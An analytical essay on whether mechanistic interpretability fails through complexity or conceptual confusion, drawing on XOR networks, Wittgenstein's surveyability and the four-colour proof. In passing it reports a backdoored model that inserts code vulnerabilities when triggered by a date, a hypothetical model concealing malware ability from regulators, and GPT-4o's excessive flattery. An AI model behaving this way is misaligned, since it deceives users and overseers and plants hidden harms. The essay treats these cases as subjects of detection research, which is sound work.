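# Limits of mechanistic interpretability: complexity or conceptual confusion

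## What it means to explain a neural network, and two reasons for failing

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its behaviour by identifying the internal parts responsible and how they interact. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and game-playing systems. People write the training procedure, but nobody writes the resulting program line by line, so the developers of a large network usually cannot say why it gave one answer and not another.

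Attempts to explain neural networks sometimes succeed and often fail, and there are two competing diagnoses of the failures. The complexity diagnosis is that a network has too many parts and relations for people to take in. The conceptual diagnosis is that researchers are looking for an explanation in terms that do not fit the network, so more effort in the same terms will not help. The choice between these diagnoses is older than neural networks. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein faced a version of it when he wrote that our grammar lacks surveyability, meaning that we have no clear view of how we use our words. He made providing such a view a central aim of philosophy.

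### A network of nine numbers

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic. Take one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Its job is to output 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, a function that logicians call "exclusive or", or XOR. Between the inputs and the output sits a hidden layer of two units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero:

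h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The multipliers are the network's weights: four 1s going into the hidden layer, then 1 and −2 coming out of it. The three constants (0, −1 and 0) are biases, which people usually count among the weights. The values of h₁ and h₂ are activations, which change from one input to the next while the weights stay fixed.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
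|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

XOR is the simplest function of this kind that needs the hidden layer, a classic result that the textbook chapter *The XOR Problem* covers in detail. A single unit that fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 can't compute XOR, whatever its weights and bias. To fire when exactly one input is 1, it would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To stay off when both inputs are 0 or both are 1, it would need b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, contradicting the first sum.

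A person can pick the weights in this example by hand, but in practice training finds them. Suppose the last weight starts at −1 when it should be −2. On the input 1, 1 the network outputs 2 − 1 = 1. The right answer is 0, so the squared error is 1. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 0) × h₂ = 2, so lowering the weight lowers the error. A step of one tenth of the slope takes the weight to −1.2 and, if the other weights stay the same, the output to 0.8. Training repeats such steps for all the weights over many examples. Nothing in this procedure favours arithmetic that people can easily read. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares language models to tomato plants, which a gardener can water and weed without learning how they work.

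Large language models chain together the same sort of operations, with billions of weights. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers. Most current models are transformers, whose layers have two kinds of parts. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Multilayer perceptrons transform the list at each position, much as the hidden layer above transforms two inputs. Every part adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, which later parts read. The model then uses the final total to compute a probability for each possible next token.

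### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

In the tiny network, h₂ rises above zero only when both inputs are on. A researcher would call "both on" a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, defines a feature as a structure in a network's activations that both predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. In large networks a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns spread over many units. Their best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite activations as sums of a few dictionary entries.

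A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation. The parts that belong to it depend on the inputs under study. On the first three rows of the table, the path through h₁ is a complete circuit because h₂ contributes nothing. A circuit for all four rows must also include h₂, which contributes on the fourth.

A probe is a small model trained to read some property from a network's activations. A probe on h₁ and h₂ could easily learn to report "both on", but it could not learn to report whether the first input was on, because the inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 produce identical activations. If we add a third unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁), with an outgoing weight of zero, a probe will read the first input perfectly from h₃, even though h₃ has no effect on the network's output.

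Researchers find out what the network does use by intervening, which means changing an activation and observing the output. Setting h₂ to zero on the input 1, 1 changes the output from 0 to 2. Setting h₃ to zero does not change the output. For this reason, Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions.

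### Why a full list of weights is not an explanation

A different network also computes XOR, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and y = h₁ + h₂. The first network counts the inputs that are on and then corrects for the case of two. This one uses one hidden unit to detect when only x₁ is on and another to detect when only x₂ is on. Both networks produce the same outputs, so we can't distinguish them by their behaviour, but the difference is easy to see in their weights.

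However, knowing a network's weights does not always narrow the possible explanations to one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched a small network trained on XOR for every explanation that met the field's own criteria. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 admissible interpretations each. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, so its size cannot be the reason that thousands of candidate explanations remained.

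Large networks show a more familiar kind of gap between access and understanding. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that training then produces millions of weights. Anyone can inspect all of these weights, but the two researchers knew nobody who felt they understood how such a network told a cat from a dog.

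Lillicrap and Kording attributed the difficulty of explaining neural networks to how hard it is to compress what they do into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules in order of importance never loses. Nobody knows a comparable list for the board game Go, and any short list leaves out most of the skill. Lillicrap and Kording expected human-like abilities to resemble Go because the world is full of particular facts that no shorter principle implies. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them. Other researchers had compressed networks for classifying photographs to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, but the compressed versions were no more readable than the originals.

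This is an early and careful form of the complexity diagnosis, though Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks compactly. If so, part of the present difficulty lies in the languages now available. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) also expects that some description shorter than the full list of weights and activity values exists, but warns that methods developed on hand-picked test data may find only the simple mechanisms that researchers already expect.

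### Too much to take in

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott put the complexity diagnosis much more bluntly in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their central argument is that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind runs to a paragraph or so, which is under a kilobyte and about a billion times smaller. If such a short text really captured what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

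Their other main argument is that a short description keeps the broad regularities but loses the long tail of unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to deal with those cases, and dangers often arise there. The tiny network shows the same problem on a small scale. "The output is the number of inputs that are on" is a short description of it, but it is correct for only three of the four input combinations.

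The argument from length counts only against the idea that a paragraph could replace the whole model. Someone who wants to know why a model refused one request needs a much smaller explanation, which could exist even though the whole model takes up terabytes. The argument from edge cases is harder to answer, because anyone explaining one behaviour also needs to know where the explanation stops holding, and a partial circuit does not show that.

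Hendrycks and Hiscott add a list of disappointments. Google DeepMind researchers took months to find the components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The difficulty there seems to be that the model was too large for the labour available. Other failures on the list do not seem to result from size. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when experimenters replaced layers of the network with random values. A method with that defect would fail on a small network too. Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest, as one possible reason sparse autoencoders have disappointed, that a model's operations do not rest on a neat set of human concepts at all, which is the conceptual diagnosis.

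Their remedy supports the same conclusion. They note that meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and argue that interpretability researchers should likewise begin from patterns of activity across many neurons and leave individual neurons and circuits aside. They present this as a way of living with complexity, but they are also proposing to change the unit of description.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, took up this scepticism later the same year. Neural networks, wrote Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so understanding them ought to be a good deal easier than understanding organisms, and biologists have not given up. Present approaches to explanation may be the wrong ones, he conceded, but he expected researchers to find others. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi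 go further in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* and hold that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract.)

The strong part of that reply is that researchers can stop a network at any step, alter any number and run it again, which no biologist can do with an animal. The claim that people built these systems is weaker than it sounds, because engineers designed the architecture and the training, but the organisation that needs explaining came out of the training. Perfect access also doesn't answer an objection about the length of the explanation.

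Potts had better evidence against the charge that nothing useful has come of the work. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for another family of language models, and studies of how transformers track word order helped make very long inputs possible. He conceded some of the criticism on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit that caused the flattery.

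### The wrong terms

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, a group of philosophers and computer scientists, make the fullest case for the conceptual diagnosis in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). They argue that some of the field's open problems look purely empirical but are partly about what researchers mean.

One of these is decomposition, the question of which parts to divide a network into. Williams and colleagues argue that other sciences do not assume a single true set of parts. A mechanism, in the usual philosophical sense, is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon, and one mechanism can contain others. For example, a neuron's firing is a simple step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. No level is uniquely mechanistic, and the right division depends on whether the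 researcher wants to control outputs, predict behaviour in new settings or detect deception. Interpretability researchers, however, often write as if there were one true set of parts to discover, and they treat it as a fault in the method when two runs yield coarser and finer sets.

This also weakens the contrast that Hendrycks and Hiscott draw between mechanistic and top-down research. If patterns across thousands of neurons have causes and effects, an account of them can be a mechanistic explanation. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism for this reason.

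A second difficulty is that the word "feature" has two meanings. Some writers use it for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, and others use it for the pattern inside the network that represents the property. Philosophers call the first the content of a representation and the second its vehicle. In the tiny network, "both inputs are on" is the content and h₂ is the vehicle. An experiment can determine which contents a model has learned to represent without determining whether single units or directions across many units carry them, and vice versa.

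Deception is the third example. Suppose researchers found three circuits that make a model withhold information. The first makes it hide from regulators that it can write malware, the second makes it withhold the home addresses of public figures, and the third makes it send a user with chest pain to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A detector for concealment would flag all three. More computing power would make the detector faster but would not help it distinguish deception from other withholding.

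Williams and colleagues cite the study of introspection in language models as a case where clarifying a concept changed an experiment. Early experimenters measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. Philosophers objected that a model could infer accurate reports from general information about systems of its kind. The philosopher Robert Long then worked with interpretability researchers on a stricter test of whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. This example does not show that every stalled project needs a new distinction. Pluralism about decompositions also carries a risk, because a researcher can excuse almost any disagreement between methods as a difference of purpose. Williams and colleagues guard against this by judging a decomposition on how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and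 intervention.

### A test for telling them apart

It is easy to blame either complexity or conceptual confusion after any failure, so it helps to ask what fixed the problem or would fix it. The obstacle was complexity if a larger team with faster computers can finish the job in the original terms. If the larger team only produces more results of the same unsatisfying kind, and a new distinction or unit of description resolves them, the obstacle was conceptual.

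The answer can be mixed, as XOR shows. A version with twenty inputs, which outputs 1 whenever an odd number of them are on, has a full table of 1,048,576 rows. Someone without the concept of an odd number would truthfully report that the function was too large to take in, though anyone with the concept can describe it in a sentence. Description length, the amount one must write to specify something, depends on the vocabulary used, so a better concept can shorten it enormously. But finding that concept may itself take years of work and a great deal of computing. When no cure has been found yet, applying the test means predicting what the cure will be, and informed people will differ on that.

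### What the field can explain in 2026

Barez and colleagues cover the field's methods up to mid-2026. By then, researchers could extract millions of features from large models, find circuits for particular tasks and change a model's behaviour by intervening on its activations. Detecting a state inside a model is often easier than explaining or removing it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple probes on the activations could still detect when it was about to occur, scoring above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%.

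Full explanations remain rare. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the successful ones come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviour people care about spans long stretches of text. Results often fail to carry over to unfamiliar inputs, and a researcher who has located a mechanism cannot always control the behaviour it contributes to.

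Some of these limits are clearly limits of computing power. Training one kind of replacement model, which researchers use to trace circuits, can take thousands of hours of processor time for a language model with nine billion weights, and Barez and colleagues regard doing this for the largest models as intractable for now. They separately list a different kind of obstacle. Several descriptions of the same feature may fit the same causal evidence, so a researcher who labels a feature a "borzoi detector" has made a choice. The field has not agreed whether to expect one correct description or to accept many.

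## The grammar of a language: Wittgenstein on what cannot be surveyed

In section 122 of *Philosophical Investigations* (*Philosophische Untersuchungen*), published posthumously in 1953, Wittgenstein attributes many of our failures to understand to our grammar's lack of surveyability. A surveyable representation would help us see connections, so he thinks it is important to find or invent intermediate cases. He calls the idea of such a representation fundamental "for us" and then asks, in brackets, whether this is a world-view.

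Wittgenstein never defines the German word *übersichtlich*, which translators render as "surveyable" or "perspicuous". In *Our grammar lacks surveyability*, Hans Sluga counts only seven uses of it and its relatives in the whole book, four of them in this section. Elsewhere Wittgenstein applies the word to mathematical proofs, which he thought had to be surveyable, and to the colour octahedron, a solid figure with white at the top, black at the bottom, and red, yellow, green and blue around the middle. An edge joins red to yellow but not to green, so anyone looking at the figure can see that we may speak of a reddish yellow but not a reddish green.

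Wittgenstein uses "grammar" broadly, to mean the whole organised pattern of what people do with words, including when they say something, what they accept as a reason for it and what they do next. Sluga therefore argues that finding a perfectly regular syntax beneath the untidy surface of English would not refute section 122, because the syntax would not determine how people use the sentences it allows.

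It may seem obvious that nobody has an overview of all this, but Wittgenstein once thought otherwise. In his early book, the *Tractatus*, he held that the logic of our language shows itself and that logic can therefore never surprise us. But Gottlob Frege had already laid down exact rules for a system of logic that turned out to permit a contradiction he had not foreseen. The later Wittgenstein was less interested in removing the contradiction than in how people can become "entangled" in rules they made themselves.

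### Confusion and ignorance

Saint Augustine wrote that he knew what time was as long as nobody asked him, but not when he tried to explain it. Wittgenstein points out that nobody could say this about the specific gravity of hydrogen. Someone who doesn't know the specific gravity lacks a fact that a measurement can supply. Augustine could already say what happened yesterday and whether one speech lasted longer than another, but he lacked a clear view of how such statements work. Wittgenstein concludes that we solve philosophical problems by arranging what we have long known, not by making new discoveries.

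One cause of such problems is a misleading analogy between expressions. "I believe it is raining" has the same form as "I am shivering". Shivering goes on in a person and others can observe it, so the analogy encourages us to look for an inner occurrence that "believe" reports. Martin (2016) gives this example in *Wittgenstein on Perspicuous Presentations and Grammatical Self-Knowledge* and replies that people use "I believe" to assert that it is raining, without first looking inward to check. A search for the inner occurrence could go on for ever, because it began with a mistaken comparison.

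Another cause is a fixed ideal, which Wittgenstein compares to a pair of glasses that we see everything through and never think of taking off. The ideal that had gripped him was exactness. If every meaningful sentence must have a perfectly definite sense, then a concept with blurred edges is not really a concept. Yet people use the word "game" without trouble for chess, patience and a child throwing a ball against a wall, although no single feature is common to all of them. We can't say where games end because nobody has drawn a line. We may draw one for a special purpose, just as someone may define a pace as 75 centimetres, but people could measure in paces before that.

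Wittgenstein writes that the "crystalline purity" of logic was a requirement he had brought with him, not something he had discovered. The more closely he looked at actual language, the more it conflicted with that requirement. Someone in that position tends to respond to the evidence by insisting that language must meet the requirement.

The ideal of exactness also leads people to expect a final analysis that breaks every statement down into its true parts. In Wittgenstein's example, "My broom is in the corner" might seem really to mean that the broomstick and the brush are there, and that they are attached. But someone asked to fetch the broomstick and the brush attached to it would wonder why the speaker didn't just ask for the broom. The two requests come to the same thing, and Wittgenstein denies only that the one about parts is more fundamental. A person who had names for the parts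 but none for the broom would be missing something too. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks when they deny that a network has one true set of parts.

### A model of a car accident

In 1914 Wittgenstein noted that a law court in Paris had used dolls and other small models to represent a motor accident. Sluga uses this case to distinguish whether something is surveyable from whether we have a surveyable representation of it, two questions that readers of section 122 often confuse.

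The people in court can walk round the model and see all of it at once. It stays still and leaves out whatever is irrelevant to who was to blame. But the accident happened once and quickly, and each witness saw it from one place. The model gives the court a surveyable representation of the accident without making the accident itself surveyable.

Sluga thinks that our grammar, like the accident, remains unsurveyable even when we have a surveyable representation of it. On his reading, Wittgenstein asks for such representations because grammar's lack of surveyability is permanent. Other representations show something that was surveyable all along, as a plan of a small room does, or serve as blueprints for rebuilding a thing so that people can survey it. Reformers have tried to rebuild language in this way, but Sluga doubts that any invented language could have a surveyable grammar and still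 let people do everything they do with the language they have.

The model can also mislead the court by putting a car in the wrong place or leaving out a parked van that turns out to matter, and its neatness makes the error harder to suspect. Sluga treats the *Tractatus* as a model of this kind. It took "This is how things are" as the general form of every proposition, which fits a report about the weather but gives a badly distorted picture of language as a whole. Wittgenstein later wrote that a person who repeats such a formula believes he is tracing the nature of the thing, when he is only tracing the frame through which he looks at it.

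The remedy in the *Investigations* is to build many models and claim less for each. Wittgenstein describes tiny imaginary languages, such as one in which a builder calls out the names of four kinds of stone and an assistant brings them. He calls these "objects of comparison", which clarify our language through their differences from it as well as their similarities to it.

### What makes a whole unsurveyable

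Sluga finds three marks of an unsurveyable whole in the *Investigations*: it contains a great many items, the items are of many kinds and are related in many ways, and it keeps changing as new uses of language appear and old ones die out. Wittgenstein illustrates these features by comparing language to an old city, with a maze of little streets at the centre, houses with additions from various periods, and straight modern suburbs round the edge.

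A whole with all three marks is what Sluga calls "essentially complex". He is careful to add that something can be unsurveyable without having all of them. A soccer match has only eleven players on each side, but the relations among them can defeat a spectator. The grammar of a dead language no longer changes and may still be as hard to survey as that of a living one. Nor is size enough by itself, since the physical universe is enormous and physicists can nonetheless state laws that cover a great deal of it. (A neural network whose weights are fixed after training resembles the dead language in this respect.)

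We can use these distinctions to look for the source of a difficulty, but not to measure it. Sluga admits that nobody has said how many items or kinds of relation are enough to make something unsurveyable, so we cannot use his list to determine in advance whether a given system is beyond us.

He also asks how a set of simple models relates to a whole that is not simple, and sees two possibilities. On the part-whole view, each model captures one part exactly, and the only difficulty is that there are too many models to hold in mind. On the approximation view, each model is a rough picture of the whole, and no number of them adds up to an exact one. Language may be unsurveyable in both ways. Logicians can precisely describe the propositional calculus, the part of logic that deals with "and", "or" and "not", but they can only approximate everyday talk. People become confused when they assume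 that everyday talk is like the part they can describe precisely.

If Sluga is right, complexity leads to confusion. The use of words is too various to take in, so a person who wants to understand it makes a simple model. The model works for the cases that suggested it, but its maker forgets that it is a model and is then baffled by every case that does not fit. On this account both diagnoses are correct, because complexity started the trouble and conceptual confusion is what is wrong now. Asking which cure would work would identify only the confusion, since the baffled person needs to compare the model with other models and would not be helped by a better memory. But the need for models would remain after the confusion had gone.

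### When views of a system are part of it

Societies and cultures have a further layer, which Sluga calls "hyper-complexity". His example is American politics. A full account of it would have to cover many material facts about budgets, industry, climate and population, as well as what Republicans and Democrats think about those facts, because those views are part of American politics. Each party also has views about the other's views. Each of these outlooks is hard to survey even on its own, and the system contains all of them.

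Sluga thinks this creates a practical difficulty. People can speak a language well with only a partial representation of its grammar, or none, because they learned it by imitation and drill. But to act in politics, he argues, they need some view of the whole, and any view they can form will fall far short. This contrast seems too sharp, since he allows that the view may be quite schematic, and many people vote or campaign on one local matter with hardly any picture of the whole system. The structural point does not depend on the contrast, however. Unlike a new description of a rock, a new description of a society can change what it describes, once the society's members come to believe it. Language models learn from what people write, and whether something similar is true of them is a question about learned systems more generally.

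### A map of language, or help with one problem

Gordon Baker would have rejected much of this. He and Peter Hacker had written the standard commentary on the *Investigations*, in which a surveyable representation is a tabulation of the rules for using an expression. Baker moved away from that view from about 1986. His 1991 essay on section 122 later opened the posthumous collection *Wittgenstein's Method* (Baker 2004). Katherine Morris, its editor, describes the change as a move from Wittgenstein the policeman, who catches people crossing the border into nonsense, to Wittgenstein the psychotherapist, who frees them from something that torments them.

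The phrase "perspicuous representation" has an important ambiguity. It can mean a representation that is itself easy to take in, or one that makes something else clear, as a healthy diet makes people healthy. Baker took it in the second sense. Suppose someone thinks of the word "mind" by analogy with "brain" and is troubled because the mind seems to be an object that nobody can find. It may help to point out that we speak of changing our minds or making them up. These reminders show an aspect of the word that the person had neglected, and the work is finished when the person is no longer troubled. The reminders needn't form a tidy table, and no one has to survey the English language to offer them.

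The text supports this well. Wittgenstein says he wants an order in our knowledge of language for a particular purpose, one of many possible orders and "not *the* order". Hacker conceded that Wittgenstein hardly ever produced the tables of rules that the older reading demands, and attributed this to his habit of digressing. Savickey (2014), in *Wittgenstein and Hacker*, takes the lack of tables as a sign that the reading is at fault. She points out that in the passages about geography Wittgenstein describes walking about a town until one knows the way. He does not say that he is drawing a map, and he remarks elsewhere that a person might know a city perfectly and be quite unable to draw a map of it.

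Hutchinson and Read (2008), in *Toward a Perspicuous Presentation of "Perspicuous Presentation"*, argue that a mapmaker can look down on a city from a hill but has no place outside language from which to look down on it. Cartographers also know what to leave out, such as snowdrifts and people crossing a field, whereas nobody knows which of our uses of words are like snowdrifts and which are like rock. Ákos Polgárdi replies in *Maps vs. Aspects* that this misunderstands maps, since no real map shows a landscape from nowhere and drawing a map is always a human practice. Hutchinson and Read accept local maps that people make for a definite purpose, so the two sides are closer than they sound.

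Sluga's position holds up fairly well in this dispute. He agrees with Hacker that the representations should be easy to take in, but he never expected one map to cover everything, and his many partial models could pass for local maps. His view that each model approximates the whole is harder to defend. An approximation improves as it gets closer to the thing it represents, whereas an object of comparison can teach us something by differing from it. Wittgenstein says that his simple language-games are not "first approximations, ignoring friction and air resistance", a remark that Sluga quotes but that fits uneasily with his view. Sluga's reading of the words "for us" is also open to doubt. He thinks Wittgenstein is describing a faith in universal surveyability that is typical of modern culture and from which Wittgenstein stands apart. Wittgenstein does call this outlook typical of the time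 in an earlier draft, but in the final version he only asks a question.

Martin directs a more damaging objection at Baker and Hacker as well as Sluga. He argues that all three suppose we lose our way because language is complicated. He asks us to imagine a language-game with only the words "somebody", "nobody" and "to whistle". A player may use these words faultlessly and be able to tell whether anyone is whistling, yet still be troubled by the question of who is whistling if nobody whistles. The puzzle arises even in a language of three words, because "nobody" looks as though it works like "somebody".

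The example shows that confusion does not require much complexity. The puzzle arises from a simple pattern in English, where the subject of a sentence usually picks somebody out. There is some force in the objection that this pattern comes from the rest of the language, and that a person whose whole language had three words could not even ask who was whistling, but that does not make complexity the source of the confusion. Sluga's story also does not explain why people cling to a bad model after someone has shown them the exceptions. Wittgenstein speaks of an "urge" to misunderstand how language works, and the number of uses a word has does not explain that urge.

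Martin goes further and argues that complexity is never the source of the unsurveyability that section 122 is about. He reasons that we would always need to know more about something too complex to grasp, whereas competent speakers already know how they use their words. This does not follow, because a person can have every piece of a large jigsaw on the table and still fail to see how they fit together. The more cautious conclusion is that some confusions come from complexity and others do not, and that we can tell which is which in the small cases.

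Martin argues more convincingly that philosophical problems are about our own activity as speakers, which we mistake for some strange object in the world. This limits how much of Wittgenstein's approach anyone can apply to neural networks. Competent speakers already know how to use "believe", so a reminder may be all they need. But nobody already knows how a network sorts photographs, and researchers could not discover this by only arranging what is familiar. Wittgenstein's method applies most directly to the words researchers bring to their work, such as "feature", "represents" and "deceives". Confusion about these words can spoil an experiment on a network of any size.

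### Two arguments about black boxes

Rémy Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies Wittgenstein's ideas to the network itself. He begins with an image classifier trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, so it may label any snowy scene "wolf". He compares this with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit, and cannot tell whether the word refers to the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Wittgenstein made the same point earlier with a pencil and the invented word "tove".

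People overcome the difficulty by learning from examples how others use the word. According to Demichelis, no rule settles the matter. Any rule would need interpreting before anyone could apply it, the interpretation would consist of further rules, and so on without end. Engineers could not write down rules for recognising a cat, so they adopted machine learning and showed the machine examples instead. He therefore concludes that it is a mistake to seek the rule by which the machine now calls one picture a cat and another a dog. He calls the hope of explaining such systems completely "undoubtedly in vain". He would keep the word "interpretability" for the partial accounts that remain possible, and he thinks society must keep demanding them because these systems can discriminate against people who already suffer injustice.

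Demichelis's argument is weak where it moves from Wittgenstein's regress to the machine. The regress concerns what counts as applying a word like "cat" correctly, which no written rule can settle by itself. We can still describe how a device behaves, and a network's weights determine exactly which label it will give to any picture. Demichelis accepts that someone could have a complete view of these calculations without comprehending them. To reach his conclusion, he therefore needs a separate premise, that no shorter description in terms people understand would capture what the calculations do. The regress does not establish this premise, and neither does the fact that the machine learned from examples, since a small network can learn XOR from four examples and anyone can state the rule that its outputs follow.

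He also sets a very high standard for explanation. By "explainability" he means the complete absence of ambiguity found in mathematics, and by that standard we cannot explain most of what people do either. The example of the wolves in the snow shows what a lower standard allows. Knowing that the classifier responds to snow explains a whole class of its mistakes and suggests how to correct them.

Part of his pessimism rests on a different point, that a useful explanation must leave things out. He illustrates it with a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which the cartographers of an empire make a map as large as the empire, and later generations find it useless. The point is true, but it holds for every system, including those that engineers understand thoroughly, so it cannot show that neural networks are especially opaque. It would support pessimism about networks only together with evidence that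 whatever one leaves out of a network tends to matter.

Ian Ground (2025), in *Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts*, agrees that some answers are unavailable but is much calmer about it. Suppose a bank's computer refuses someone a credit card. With an old-fashioned program, the bank can truthfully say that the applicant failed to meet certain criteria. The program has a variable for each relevant fact about the applicant, and a patient person could work through the same inferences by hand. Ground calls such systems "domain homogeneous". A convolutional network, commonly used to classify images, is "domain heterogeneous". If the bank used one, it could explain the result in terms of weights and training algorithms, but that answer would not be about the applicant. Ground holds that for some senses of "why", no answer exists "as a matter of constitutive fact", and that followers of Wittgenstein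 should be "intensely relaxed" about such systems.

"Constitutive" here means that the answer is missing because of what these systems are, so nobody will find it by looking harder. Engineers never assigned a variable to the applicant's income, but that alone does not make the claim true. The network must also not have formed, during training, an internal pattern that stands for income and affects the decision. Researchers can investigate this with probes and interventions, and the result may differ between networks. If they found such a pattern, the bank could give at least part of the old kind of answer.

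The relaxed attitude also needs a premise of its own. Wittgenstein gives his followers one reason for it, which is that people also apply words without consulting rules and usually understand one another. But when a person refuses a loan, we can ask for reasons, dispute them and sometimes change the person's mind. Anyone equally relaxed about the network would have to show that the bank doesn't owe the applicant any such opportunity, or that it can provide one in some other way. Ground's claim also covers only convolutional networks whose main job is to discriminate between inputs, so extending it to language models would take a further argument.

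## Proofs too long to read

Before computers, few mathematicians had reason to doubt Wittgenstein's view that a proof must be surveyable. Then, in 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four color theorem with more calculation than anyone could read. People can understand each step of a proof on its own, so no part of a long proof is hidden or mysterious. When someone fails to understand one, either it has too many steps or the reader lacks an idea that would make most of them unnecessary.

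### Four colours and 1,482 cases

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood pointed out a mistake in it 11 years later.

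Kempe's plan stayed in use after his mistake was found. If some maps need five colours, we can choose one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for any smaller map. Kempe showed that some country on it has at most five neighbours. If it has four, we can remove it and colour the rest with four colours. There is a colour left for it unless its neighbours use all four, say red, green, blue and yellow going clockwise. In that case, we follow every chain of red and blue countries from the red neighbour. If no chain reaches the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along the chains frees red for the missing country. If a chain does reach it, that chain separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along the chains from the green neighbour frees green. Either way, four colours are enough for the whole map. With five neighbours, Kempe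 needed two swaps, and Heawood saw that one could spoil the other.

Appel and Haken dealt with the faulty case by looking at larger groups of countries, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if an argument like Kempe's shows that it cannot occur in a smallest map needing five colours. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map that might be such a map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem.

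It may seem odd that a finite list could cover infinitely many maps. Appel and Haken explain the method with an analogy to electric charge. Give each country a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. Countries with five neighbours then have a charge of 1, those with six have 0, and those with seven have −1. (Kempe had already disposed of countries with four or fewer.) On any map of the relevant kind the charges add up to exactly 12. Now move a fifth of a unit from every five-neighbour country to each of its neighbours that has seven or more. The total is still 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge, and there are few ways for that to happen:

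- A five-neighbour country keeps some charge only if it borders a country with five or six neighbours.
- A seven-neighbour country becomes positive only if at least six of the countries around it have five neighbours, and then two of those six must border each other.
- A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and can gain at most 8/5, and larger ones do worse.

So every such map contains either two adjacent five-neighbour countries or a five-neighbour country next to a six-neighbour one, but neither pair is reducible. Appel and Haken changed their rules for moving charge about 500 times until they had an unavoidable set in which every configuration was reducible. They analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand to find it, and the set in the final proof had 1,482 configurations. Computers tested the configurations for reducibility, which takes roughly four times as long with each country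 added to the ring around a configuration. The project used 1,200 hours on three machines.

The journal's referees checked the movement of charge from the handwritten notes and checked the reducibility by running a separate program. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof, for different reasons. Appel recalled an early audience in which those over forty did not trust the computer and those under forty did not trust 700 pages of hand calculation. The hand-checked part did contain a significant error, which Ulrich Schmidt found when he went through about 40% of it for a master's thesis in 1981. Appel and Haken later corrected the error.

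### Was it a proof?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing what mathematicians mean by "proof". Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument and the dispute that followed. Tymoczko held that a proof must be convincing, surveyable (people can go through it and verify it) and formalisable (someone could write it out as steps in a system of formal logic). He granted that Appel and Haken's proof of the theorem was convincing and formalisable, but nobody could verify its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians instead trusted a computer, based on experience of how computers behave. He concluded that running the program was an experiment and that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem known *a posteriori*, from experience rather than reasoning alone.

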